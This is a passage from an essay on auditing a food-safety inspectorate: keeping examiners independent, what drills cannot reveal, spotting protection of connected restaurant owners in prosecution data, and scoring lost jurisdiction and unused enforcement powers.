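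A friendly examiner could defeat the purpose of the inspectorate's ratings and drills. Examiners should therefore be assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a fund that the optimiser does not control, and a second team should repeat their checks. These measures worked for Gujarat's pollution auditors. The examiner also needs protected resources of its own, including staff and data, because an optimiser that could not corrupt it might try to cut them off instead. The Pentagon has an independent office that tests new weapons, and in 2026 its staff told auditors that reduced staffing and lost expertise could let weapons with unresolved problems reach soldiers, according to Legis1. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that the office also relies on a contractor-managed system for its test data.

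### What a drill cannot test

A drill measures what inspectors are able to do. An inspectorate could pass one in March and then order all its inspectors to stand down until the next, and only the ordinary records of inspections and prosecutions would show that they had stopped working.

A drill also cannot show whether inspectors would act against someone powerful. An examiner could include an imaginary case against a restaurant owned by the minister's brother, but inspectors risk nothing by recommending a prosecution in a drill. The officers in Seoul had to decide while their careers, and possibly their liberty, were at stake. Disguising the case as real would mean deceiving the staff and making false allegations about a real person.

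Real decisions are better evidence. Suppose over five years the inspectorate prosecutes nine in ten serious violations at ordinary restaurants, but only 10 out of 40 at restaurants whose owners have ties to the government. Unless those 40 cases were unusually weak, somebody is protecting the owners. The examiner would also have to compare inspections, because the safest way to protect an owner is not to inspect the restaurant at all, so that no violation is recorded.

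A loss of jurisdiction could raise the score. If the legislature lets large meat plants certify themselves, they may disappear from the register, leaving a sample that is easier to inspect. The examiner should keep sampling from the types of business that the inspectorate covered on a fixed date and count any premises that inspectors may no longer enter as a failure.

Unused enforcement powers are the hardest to assess. Suppose the inspectorate last closed a meat plant 12 years ago. A drill can check that its lawyers still know how to draft the order, but not that the police would enforce it or that a judge would uphold it. South Africa's Public Protector had a constitutional power whose force remained in dispute until a president ignored it and others went to court. The Army's "qualified yes" would accurately describe such powers. The inspectorate could publish the date it last used each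 power and mark those unused for five years as undemonstrated.

The label would not prove that anything was wrong, since meat plants may obey the rules out of fear of closure. Requiring the inspectorate to use every power regularly would be worse, because it might close a safe plant just to stay in practice.
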